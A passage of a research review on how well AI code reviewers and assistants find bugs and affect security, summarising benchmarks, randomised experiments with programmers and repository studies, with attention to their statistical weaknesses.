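AI reviewers find more of the known bugs when they use more computation. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, from low to maximum increased its recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking for a more comprehensive list of findings added up to 5.8 points for about 10% more money, while the best arrangement of several cooperating agents added 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. Asking Opus 5 for a comprehensive list made almost no difference, probably because its reviews were already long.

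### False alarms

CRBugBench measures only recall, so an agent can improve its score by writing more comments. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the first comment counts, Opus 5's lead shrinks from 24 points to 6. Some of the extra comments identified real bugs, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many wasted the developer's time.

A low false-alarm rate is just as hard to interpret by itself. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a tool can look more precise by discarding its doubtful findings before anyone sees them, and its precision score doesn't account for the real bugs among them.

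Jin and Chen (2026) measured false alarms directly in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five older models matched pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. When the models also had to explain and fix any fault, they rejected 60.7% of the correct programs on average.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the test with six newer models and found that much of the problem came from incorrect labels. For one of the three collections of programs, the scoring code never ran the tests, so any program that loaded counted as passing. With the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct. After a first audit of the labels, the figure was 16.0%, on a set that now included Java programs. It fell to 5.9% when Farrag also removed programs in which later checks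 had found real bugs. These checks concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so 5.9% may slightly understate how often the models reject correct programs. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

At these rates, if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, the models would reject nearly all 10 and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of the rejections would be wrong. The models' fixes worked for 93% of the buggy programs they rejected. When they rejected correct programs, 29% of their fixes failed the programs' tests or didn't run. A team that applied every fix automatically would therefore repair about nine of the buggy programs and break one or two of the correct ones.

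Those programs are short and come with written requirements. *SWR-Bench* (2025) uses real changes, including some that needed no correction, and counts any comment on those as a false alarm. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead scores agents on both the known bugs they find and the share of their comments that are useful. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, scored well on usefulness (78.0%) but found only 8.1% of the bugs. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

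The best agents in *CR-Bench-v2* found about a third of the bugs. They ran on older models, which probably explains the apparent conflict with CRBugBench. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the two benchmarks are probably about equally hard.

### Whether developers act on the comments

A review comment removes a bug only if somebody acts on it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in open-source Python projects. Developers had marked as resolved 72.9% of the threads started by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those started by Cursor and 54.8% of those started by OpenAI's Codex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared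 with 56.5% of those made by humans. For suggestions about defects, the figures were 16.7% and 53.7%.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Developers can mark a thread as resolved without changing any code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code moved closer to the suggested text, which leaves out developers who fixed the same problem in another way. In a sample of AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted, 24.0% had been fixed in another way and 28.7% were incorrect. The share of AI comments that lead to a repair is therefore probably above 17%, and may be well below 73%.

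The benefit of AI review can be much smaller if developers don't act on its comments. If an agent identifies 64% of the bugs that human reviewers miss and developers act on half of those comments (a hypothetical rate), the number of escaped bugs falls by 32%. Developers may act more often on serious bugs than on the average comment. However, in a controlled experiment described in the next section, AI-written reviews did not help expert developers find more of the serious bugs.

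### Bugs that only a specification reveals

Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that looks reasonable and is wrong only because it breaks a rule written down elsewhere. Each of the three small experiments used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Each AI model reviewed each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are worked examples that give the correct result for a particular input and fail if the code returns something else.

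The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early, and Claude found all five bugs every time. In the second, the bugs broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between known points with a straight line instead of the logarithmic method that is conventional in the market. All five reviews of that function raised a concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

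An earlier attempt at the second experiment went wrong because the descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions, and the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones. The mistake suggests that writing the relevant rule next to the code is an easy precaution for teams that use AI review.

The third experiment used four AI tools, which found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. One function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as the main diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed it. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule. A developer who relied on such a review would become more confident in the wrong code.

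The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs. Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, so the result does not show how many bugs an ordinary team's specifications would catch. The 20 misses on the medical function concern a single rule, so they are weak evidence of how often AI reviewers lack the knowledge they need.

Kwon shows that repeated runs on the same files can be misleading. Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran several review set-ups three times on each, which gave 24 results per set-up. A set-up that made two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for one that made a single pass. A standard test gave p = 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant, but it treated the runs as independent even though each file was reviewed three times.

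But runs on the same file tended to succeed or fail together. Counted by file, the two-pass set-up did better on five, and the other three were ties. If the set-ups were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon also found that two set-ups whose first passes used identical prompts had found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs by the end of that pass. This difference is larger than anything the second pass added. By Kwon's calculation, a reliable comparison needs 12 to 25 different cases, depending on the size of the effect, and more runs on the same eight files would not help. Each of Zietsman's experiments had five.

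## Controlled experiments with programmers

A randomised experiment can show how having a tool changes the code people write. Tests on known bugs measure only what the tool can find, and comparing teams that use it with teams that don't can mislead, because more careful teams may be more likely to adopt it. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets the tool, so any other difference between the groups, such as skill or caution, is also due to chance. A statistical test can then estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

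This costs realism. Few professionals will give a researcher more than a few hours, so most experiments use short tasks in code that the participants have never seen. Samples are also small, partly because, as *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) notes, software developers are particularly hard to recruit. Suppose that 40% of programs written without a tool contain a vulnerability and that the tool lowers this to 34%, a reduction of 15%. If each person writes one program, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold needs about

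$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.24+0.2244}{0.0036} \approx 1{,}011$$

people in each group. If the tool halved the rate to 20%, about 78 people per group would be enough. The experiments below that looked for defects had at most about 50 people per group, so most of them could reliably detect only very large effects.

### Two early experiments with Codex

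In 2022, two university teams tested programmers who had access to Codex, an early family of OpenAI models for writing code. These models continued the text they were given but could not run the program or explore a project, as today's agents can. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, though later researchers still use them for comparison.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of small security-related tasks. The 33 participants randomly chosen to use an AI assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied any answers they liked. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of participants whose answers had no security mistakes on the five tasks the researchers scored.

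| Task | With AI (33 people) | Without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others wrote code open to SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command in place of a name. On the signing task, one participant received code that lacked an import statement, added the statement, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the answer. The code worked but was insecure, and tests of whether it worked could not detect that.

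On every task, participants with AI rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. Within the AI group, those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the worst answers. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 7% of it is one person. Perry and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for security classes, student status and programming experience. AI had no significant effect on any single task after they corrected for testing several tasks. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold).

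In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Half had an assistant that used code-cushman-001, a smaller and faster Codex model, to suggest the next few lines whenever they paused. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together and marking the security bugs, without knowing which students had the assistant.

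The researchers tested whether they could rule out that AI raised the number of severe bugs per line by more than 10%, a margin borrowed from medical trials. They did not test whether the groups differed. They could rule out such an increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), even though the AI group's average there was 22% lower.

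The result depends on whether bugs are counted per line or per function. The AI group averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly more than the other group's 2.09. The two measures can disagree because longer functions spread the same bugs over more lines, and because one measure averages over people and the other over functions. The totals differ much more. The AI group produced 204 compiling functions containing 451 severe bugs, and the other group produced 139 containing 290. That is 47% more functions and 56% more severe bugs from groups of nearly equal size. This is the effect of code volume described earlier, although on a real project someone would eventually have written the missing functions and added more bugs.

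Dropout can also bias a randomized experiment. Sandoval and colleagues assigned 105 students, but only 58 submitted code. If the assistant kept some struggling students from giving up, the AI group would have ended up with weaker programmers, making AI look worse than it was.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, the easy answer was insecure, and avoiding it required knowing about a particular danger, such as a weak cipher or SQL injection. Codex had learned from public code, which contains many insecure examples. In the shopping list task, security depended mostly on handling memory carefully throughout, which students did badly with or without AI help. Students in the AI group wrote 60% of their code by hand, and that part contained 63% of their bugs, so the suggestions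 were about as faulty as the students' own work. AI also made no clear difference to security on the one C task in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

The participants also used the assistants differently. A person who asks for a whole function and pastes it in has fewer chances to notice a mistake than one who accepts a few lines at a time.

Finally, the two experiments tested different statistical questions. With samples this small, a result is likely to show neither that AI makes code worse nor that it is safe. Neither experiment supports a general statement about AI and security, even for the models of 2022.

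### Later assistants and the flaws that remain

With newer AI models, people finish more of the work, but the gain in security is much less clear. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers each do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. They randomized the order and which task each developer did with Copilot.

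The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everybody succeeded, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Twenty of 22 people produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the programs was fully secure, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security. On the connection task, 18 of the 22 people with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Nobody checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could have impersonated the server. Because everyone made this mistake, the experiment shows that Copilot didn't prevent it, but can't show whether Copilot makes it more likely.

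The security comparison on the Gmail task is also weak because Mousavi and colleagues assessed only programs that worked or nearly worked, which left out some of the people who had struggled without Copilot. The remaining unaided programmers were probably better than average, so the comparison may understate any benefit of Copilot. However, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, all of which were insecure.

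*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers who built a small Python website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. On a security scale from 0 to 5, working solutions averaged 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 with no AI. None of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the difference between the paid version and no AI (p = 0.065).

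The results varied by type of flaw. Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini (19% against 40%), and so was SQL injection (about 10% against 21%). But about 95% of the sites, with or without AI, had no protection against forged requests, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command to the site. Gemini seems to have helped where the usual way to write the requested code is now also the safe way, but it made little difference where safety required an extra step that nobody had requested. The missing certificate check in the Copilot experiment fits the same pattern.

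In the Codex experiment, SQL injection vulnerabilities were more common among participants with AI than among those without it, but in this experiment they were less common. Better models are a likely reason, but the tasks and the participants also differed. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of their 189 participants for using the wrong tools (7 from the group without AI and 23 from the Gemini groups). The remaining groups may therefore differ in more than their access to Gemini.

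Chatterjee and colleagues did report fewer bugs with Copilot in a six-week trial at ANZ Bank, described in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). About 100 participants solved short programming problems in Python, and they were 42% faster with Copilot. Such problems usually have a precise statement and a known solution, and an assistant is most likely to do well under those conditions.

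### Changing code that somebody else wrote with AI

AI-assisted code might work well at first but be harder for the next person to understand, which would lead to more mistakes later. Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to the search function of a Java recipe website, some with AI and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants extended the search function again, all without AI. Each was randomly assigned code from either an AI user (40 people) or someone who had worked without AI (35 people).

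| Second-phase result | After AI-assisted code | After unaided code | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code lines run by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was significant. The quality score comes from CodeScene, a program that looks for features associated with hard-to-maintain code, such as deeply nested conditions. A second, Bayesian analysis found a small advantage, about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale, for code that regular AI users had written with AI.

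These results are stronger evidence against a severe harm than against a moderate effect. The researchers had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It had 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The times are also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many estimated their working time afterward.

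The first phase was not randomised. Borg and colleagues let people who preferred AI use it, partly so that fewer would break the rules, and the AI users included more Java beginners. Random assignment in the second phase made the programmers in that phase comparable, but not those in the first. The experiment therefore compares code by people who like working with AI to code by people who don't. The second analysis adjusts for their Java skill and experience with AI.

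It also provides little evidence about defects. In both phases, the researchers excluded every solution that failed the acceptance tests, so the results would not show whether AI caused more of these failures. Nobody counted the defects that the tests missed.

The participants worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with Copilot and ChatGPT. Even with these tools, four AI users in the first phase added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most also had the highest quality scores. But the score is an average, and a project ten times as long can be harder to maintain even if each file is tidy.

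### Trials that measured speed

The largest and most realistic trials mostly measured output. Borg and colleagues summarise three combined trials by Cui and colleagues (not the Cui who studied analysers), with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Over two to eight months, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week. The only indication of quality was how often the software built successfully, which fell at Accenture but did not change across the three companies combined. Most defects discussed so far, including the wrong mean in `late_mean`, don't stop a program from building.

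In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in several large projects, with and without the AI editor Cursor. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated that it had made them 20% more productive. Newer agents are far more capable, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to doubt surveys in which developers say that AI has improved their code, especially since the Codex users also misjudged how secure their work was.

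Most evidence on coding agents and defects comes from designs other than controlled experiments. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), for example, studied merged changes in public repositories. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used fuzzing to compare programs built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with release-quality programs that people had written without AI. This tests the finished software directly, but the results also depend on how carefully somebody directed the agent. The researchers followed what they considered best practice, so an ordinary team might get worse results with the same agent.

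### Code review with an AI's notes

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that AI can change where people look for defects. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, and 29 experienced developers carried out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

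Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points. They reported more minor problems than developers who worked alone, but did not find more of the severe ones. They concentrated on the places the AI had mentioned, while those working alone commented on a much wider variety of places. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

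The experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement for severe problems because it included so few of them. By the proportions Tufano and colleagues give, only about 14 of the 48 planted problems made the program behave wrongly, and the rest made it harder to read or maintain. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current AI reviewers and was given only the program's text and a one-sentence request.

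Reviewers may still focus on the places the AI points to even when the model is stronger. Yang and colleagues reached 82.1% on CRBugBench by adding up what people and AI each find, which assumes that people search just as widely after reading the AI's comments. If they looked only where the AI pointed, the total would fall to the 71.9% that the AI finds alone. A team could guard against this by having reviewers read a change before they see the AI's comments, although this experiment didn't test that order.

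### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 participants reviewed a code change that contained vulnerabilities. Simply asking reviewers to focus on security increased their chance of detecting a vulnerability about eightfold. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change.

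Many of the reviewers evidently had the knowledge to find the problem but weren't looking for it. The detection rates in earlier sections therefore depend on the reviewers' instructions as well as their skill. Such instructions would probably have less effect in a company that attached them to every change, since people stop noticing routine requests.

Mousavi and colleagues tried a similar request on AI. They returned to 38 of their participants' saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. Only two participants had deliberately raised security with Copilot. But Copilot didn't fix several flaws in the Gmail programs, such as the missing protection against forged requests, and it couldn't undo the developers' decision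 to store a secret key in an unprotected file. Asking for security helps when the reviewer, human or AI, can already recognize a secure version of the code.

### Static and dynamic typing

The best-known experiments on type systems, by Stefan Hanenberg and colleagues, compared static typing, which checks types before a program runs, with dynamic typing, which checks them as it runs. *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (Hanenberg, 2010) used a purpose-built programming language in two versions that differed only in their type systems. This avoided the many other differences that complicate most comparisons of languages, but it also meant that participants had no experience with the language and could not use familiar libraries.

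Forty-nine students spent about 27 hours each writing a parser, a program that works out the structure of text. Static typing did not significantly change how long the parser took to write or how well it worked. On a smaller part of the assignment, the students using dynamic typing were faster.

A later experiment was more favourable to static types. Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability*, asked 33 participants to work on existing programs in both Java, which has static types, and Groovy, a related language used here without static types. Static types helped participants use undocumented code and fix type errors faster, but did not help them fix errors in the program's logic.

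These results are compatible because types show what each part of a program expects, which helps somebody who inherits undocumented code more than somebody who wrote the whole program alone in one stretch and remembers it. Real projects resemble the first case more closely. Types did not help with logic errors, which is consistent with type checkers catching only 15% of the JavaScript bugs that Gao and colleagues studied.

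But the time spent fixing a known error doesn't measure how many errors reach users. The parser experiment did measure whether the program worked, but with 49 people it was too small to detect a 15% reduction in faulty programs, so it doesn't contradict their figure.

### Everyday tools against formal verification

None of these experiments gave some programmers everyday tools and others a proof assistant, and no randomised trial of that kind appears to exist. It would be very hard to run, because learning to verify software takes far longer than a two-hour session and a proof of a realistic program can take specialists months. Researchers would learn little about ordinary programmers if they recruited only people who already knew how to write proofs, and if they trained beginners, they would mostly be measuring how well beginners learn.

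A trial could measure how many defects remain outside a proof, and what the same team could have fixed if it had spent the time on tests and review. A trial isn't needed to establish what the proof covers. The lack of a trial is not evidence that the two approaches work equally well.

Without a controlled experiment, the comparison has to rely on finished projects. The teams that choose formal verification often have unusual skill, money and patience, and their software might have had few defects anyway. AI agents could make a fairer test affordable, because researchers can run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times and randomly choose which runs must also produce a proof. Researchers would not have to recruit programmers, but the results might not carry over to human teams.

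## Statistical studies of software repositories

A project's version history shows who changed which lines and when, and its bug tracker shows what later went wrong. By linking the two, researchers can check whether files or projects that used a practice had fewer defects afterwards. These studies cover years of real work by thousands of programmers, which no experiment does, but the researchers don't assign the practice at random.

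Suppose a company has an encryption module and a settings page. Encryption is hard, and programmers put 10 defects into the module. Two senior reviewers read every change because everyone knows the module is risky. They catch 5 of the defects, and the other 5 reach users. The settings page is easy, and programmers put only 2 defects into it. A colleague approves the changes without reading them, so both defects reach users. In the company's records, the heavily reviewed module has more than twice as many escaped defects as the settings page, even though review stopped 5 defects in the module and none on the page.

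The difficulty of code affects both how much review it gets and how many defects it has, a problem statisticians call confounding. The same problem arises when comparing tools, since a team that adopts a strict type checker may also write more tests. Researchers can adjust for measurable factors such as file size, but repository records rarely show how hard the code was to get right.

### Code review and defects after release

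Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 139 papers and found that researchers had mostly tested new review tools offline, without human subjects. Much of the evidence on how review affects working projects therefore comes from the projects' own records.

The best-known study of this kind is *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014). It covers Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and two smaller projects. Components with little review participation, for example those with many undiscussed changes, tended to have more defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that low participation was associated with up to five additional defects in a component, and leaving many changes unreviewed with up to two.

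They later extended the analysis, and *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the extended version with the same Qt data, which McIntosh provided, and six releases of Google's Chrome browser. Each data point was one directory of code in one release. A regression used the directory's history to predict how many defects people reported between that release and the next. The predictors included traditional measures, such as size, number of authors and past defects, and measures of review, such as the length of discussions and the number of rushed reviews (those faster than 200 lines an hour).

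The table shows adjusted R² for five of the releases. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between directories that the model accounts for, with a deduction for each extra predictor.

| Release | With review measures | Without review measures |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qt 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Chrome 39 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chrome 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chrome 41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Krutauz and colleagues concluded that models without the review measures fitted as well as models with them, or better. The predictive value of individual review measures also varied between releases and projects. Rushed reviews were not retained in the Qt 5.0 model but were among the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1. Discussion length mattered in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. When they discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he did not believe review measures could outweigh the traditional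 ones.

### How correlated predictors hide or create an effect

A busy directory has more changes, more authors, more reviews and more defects. In Chrome 39, 69.8% of directories with at least 36 reviews had a defect after release, compared with 18.3% of those with fewer than 10. In Qt 5.0, the figure was 42.3% for directories with two or more changes that nobody had discussed, and 5.6% for directories with no such changes. Both measures are counts that are higher in busy directories, so these differences alone do not show that review causes defects or that discussion prevents them.

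Take a model that already contains past defects, and add the number of undiscussed changes. Let $r_1$ be the correlation of new defects with past defects, $r_2$ their correlation with undiscussed changes, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two predictors. The additional share of variation that the model then accounts for is

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_2 - r_1\rho)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With invented values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, undiscussed changes alone would account for 25% of the variation. Adding them to a model that already includes past defects would account for only another 0.1%, because past defects already account for nearly all of the same variation.

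The correlation also makes each predictor's estimated effect less certain. At $\rho = 0.8$, the margin of error is about 1.7 times what it would be if the predictors were unrelated. Researchers therefore usually drop one predictor from each highly correlated pair, but the choice is partly a matter of judgement. McIntosh and colleagues dropped past defects from their Qt 5.0 model as redundant, while Krutauz and colleagues kept them. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, because review measures can act as a proxy for past defects in a model that omits them.

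Krutauz and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian network, which shows which measures remain linked when the others are known and doesn't require anyone to choose predictors in advance. In the combined data, only three measures were directly linked to later defects: past defects, size, and the number of minor authors (people who had made less than 5% of a directory's changes). The review measures were linked to defects only through other measures.

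None of this proves that review is useless. If a directory has had careless review for years, it will have many past defects, and a model that adjusts for past defects will hide part of the harm. Chrome also requires review of every change, so its data can be used to compare different amounts and styles of review, but not review with no review. If reviewers concentrate on risky code, as in the encryption example, the risk of the code can offset the benefit of review.

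The replication undermines the narrower claim that longer discussions or more reviewers mean fewer defects. A manager who set targets for either would have little reason to expect fewer bugs.

### What reviewers miss

Other studies start from known bugs and trace each one back to the review that missed it, usually with `git blame`, as was done for CRBugBench. Estimates of the share of reviews that missed a bug are around 54 to 56%. For example, *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) found that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had introduced bugs.

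The figure counts reviews that missed at least one bug, and the same review may have caught several others, so it does not show that review catches less than half of all bugs. Krutauz and colleagues summarise a 1976 IBM study in which formal inspection found 82% of the known defects. If every change contained four defects (an invented number) and reviewers caught each with a probability of 82%, they would still miss at least one in 55% of changes, because $1 - 0.82^4 = 0.55$.

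Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one, using records from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, which requires review of every change. They found 516 reviews of the first kind and identified 374 of the second by tracing defects that developers fixed later. The table gives some of the larger categories.

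| Type of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Resource not released properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers did well when a few lines of code revealed the problem, but badly when they had to follow an object through a large part of the program or imagine what an unusual input would do. A simple static analyser could also have caught some of the defects they found most reliably, such as calls to dangerous functions. Fuzzing is better suited to unchecked input, because the fault often shows only when the program runs.

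Some of the contrast comes from how Paul and colleagues collected the reviews. They found the successful ones by searching comments for 105 words, including "race", "leak" and `strcpy`, a dangerous C function. The search would have missed a reviewer who caught unchecked input by asking "can this be negative?" But the list also contained "permission" and "privilege", so the search is less likely to explain the poor result for access control. Because the two groups came from separate searches, the totals don't show that reviewers caught 516 of every 890 security defects.

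A regression on the same reviews showed that reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched many directories. They were more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix, whereas the AI reviewers in CRBugBench did worse on those changes. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

Two other results show how hard it is to infer causes from such data. Reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect, possibly because they got the hardest changes or had the most reviews waiting. Longer reviews were more likely to have caught a defect, but finding a defect also makes a review longer, because the author has to fix it.

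### Programming languages and types

In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), Ray, Posnett and colleagues examined 729 projects in 17 languages. They labelled a commit as a bug fix if its message contained words such as "bug" or "fix". They related the number of fixes to the language, adjusting for the project's size, age, and number of developers and commits. Eleven languages had a statistically significant association with defects. Languages with stricter type systems tended to have somewhat fewer defects, though Ray and colleagues described the effect as modest.

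*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed Ray and colleagues' data and found serious errors. Ray and colleagues had identified TypeScript by the file ending `.ts`, which some programs also use for translations of their menus and messages. The first "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, years before the language existed, and only 16 of the 41 supposed TypeScript projects contained any TypeScript. Programmers checked a sample of 400 commits by hand and judged that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes. After Berger and colleagues corrected the data and the statistics, only four of the eleven associations between language and defects remained, and the differences were very small.

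The original researchers replied that Berger and colleagues had largely reproduced their results, since both teams found small effects. That is a fair defense of their own cautious wording, but many people had cited the 2014 study as evidence that some languages cause fewer bugs, a claim the data can't support.

The data can't rule out a useful effect either. If 36 of every 100 labelled fixes are not bug fixes, a language that prevented 15% of real bugs would lower the count of labelled fixes only from 100 to about 90. Differences in how teams work and what they build could easily hide a change of that size.

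In the comparison mentioned earlier, Bogner and Merkel (2022) studied 604 JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub and found that bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in the TypeScript projects. According to the analyser SonarQube, the TypeScript code had fewer signs of poor design per line and was easier to understand. But TypeScript developers took longer on average to fix a bug (33.0 days against 31.9). TypeScript projects that used the wildcard type "any" less did not have a smaller share of bug-fix commits, though they scored better on the other measures.

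The share of commits that are bug fixes depends partly on how teams commit their work. A team that commits each fix separately will have a higher share than one that bundles fixes with new features, even if both fix the same number of bugs. The result is therefore weak evidence against types. Company records that follow one product over time, such as Google's figures on Rust in Android, at least avoid the differences between unrelated projects.

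### Finding the code that AI wrote

In Bogner and Merkel's data, TypeScript did better than JavaScript on analyser results but worse on bug-fix figures. This is a reason to be cautious about studies of AI-written code, most of which count analyser warnings rather than bugs. In the test on 20,000 snapshots described earlier, warnings distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code about as well as guessing would.

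Researchers also have to work out which code AI wrote. Some look for an AI tool's name in the commit record and others look for its configuration files, while *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) dates a project's adoption of AI from the first recorded AI chat. Each method misses a lot. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025, but a search for the agent's own account finds only 3.3% of them. For OpenAI's Codex, an earlier census found more than 814,000 pull requests (proposed changes), but only 843 commits in the version history carried its name. Merging a pull request often removes the agent's name from the record.

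If researchers rely on only one kind of trace to identify AI-written code, they will count some of it as human-written, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identified commits made with AI tools only by explicit traces, such as a tool's email address or a line crediting it as co-author. The study collected about 302,600 of these commits from 6,299 projects and ran static analysers on the code before and after each one. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning. Of the 484,366 new warnings, 89.3% concerned maintainability (unused variables, for example), 6.0% correctness and 4.7% security.

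About 0.5% of commits (1,650) introduced correctness warnings, averaging more than 17 warnings each. Most of the warnings were for undefined names. In one case, the agent Devin passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. An analyser catches undefined names easily, so the low rate is little evidence of how often commits introduced other mistakes, such as dividing by the wrong number.

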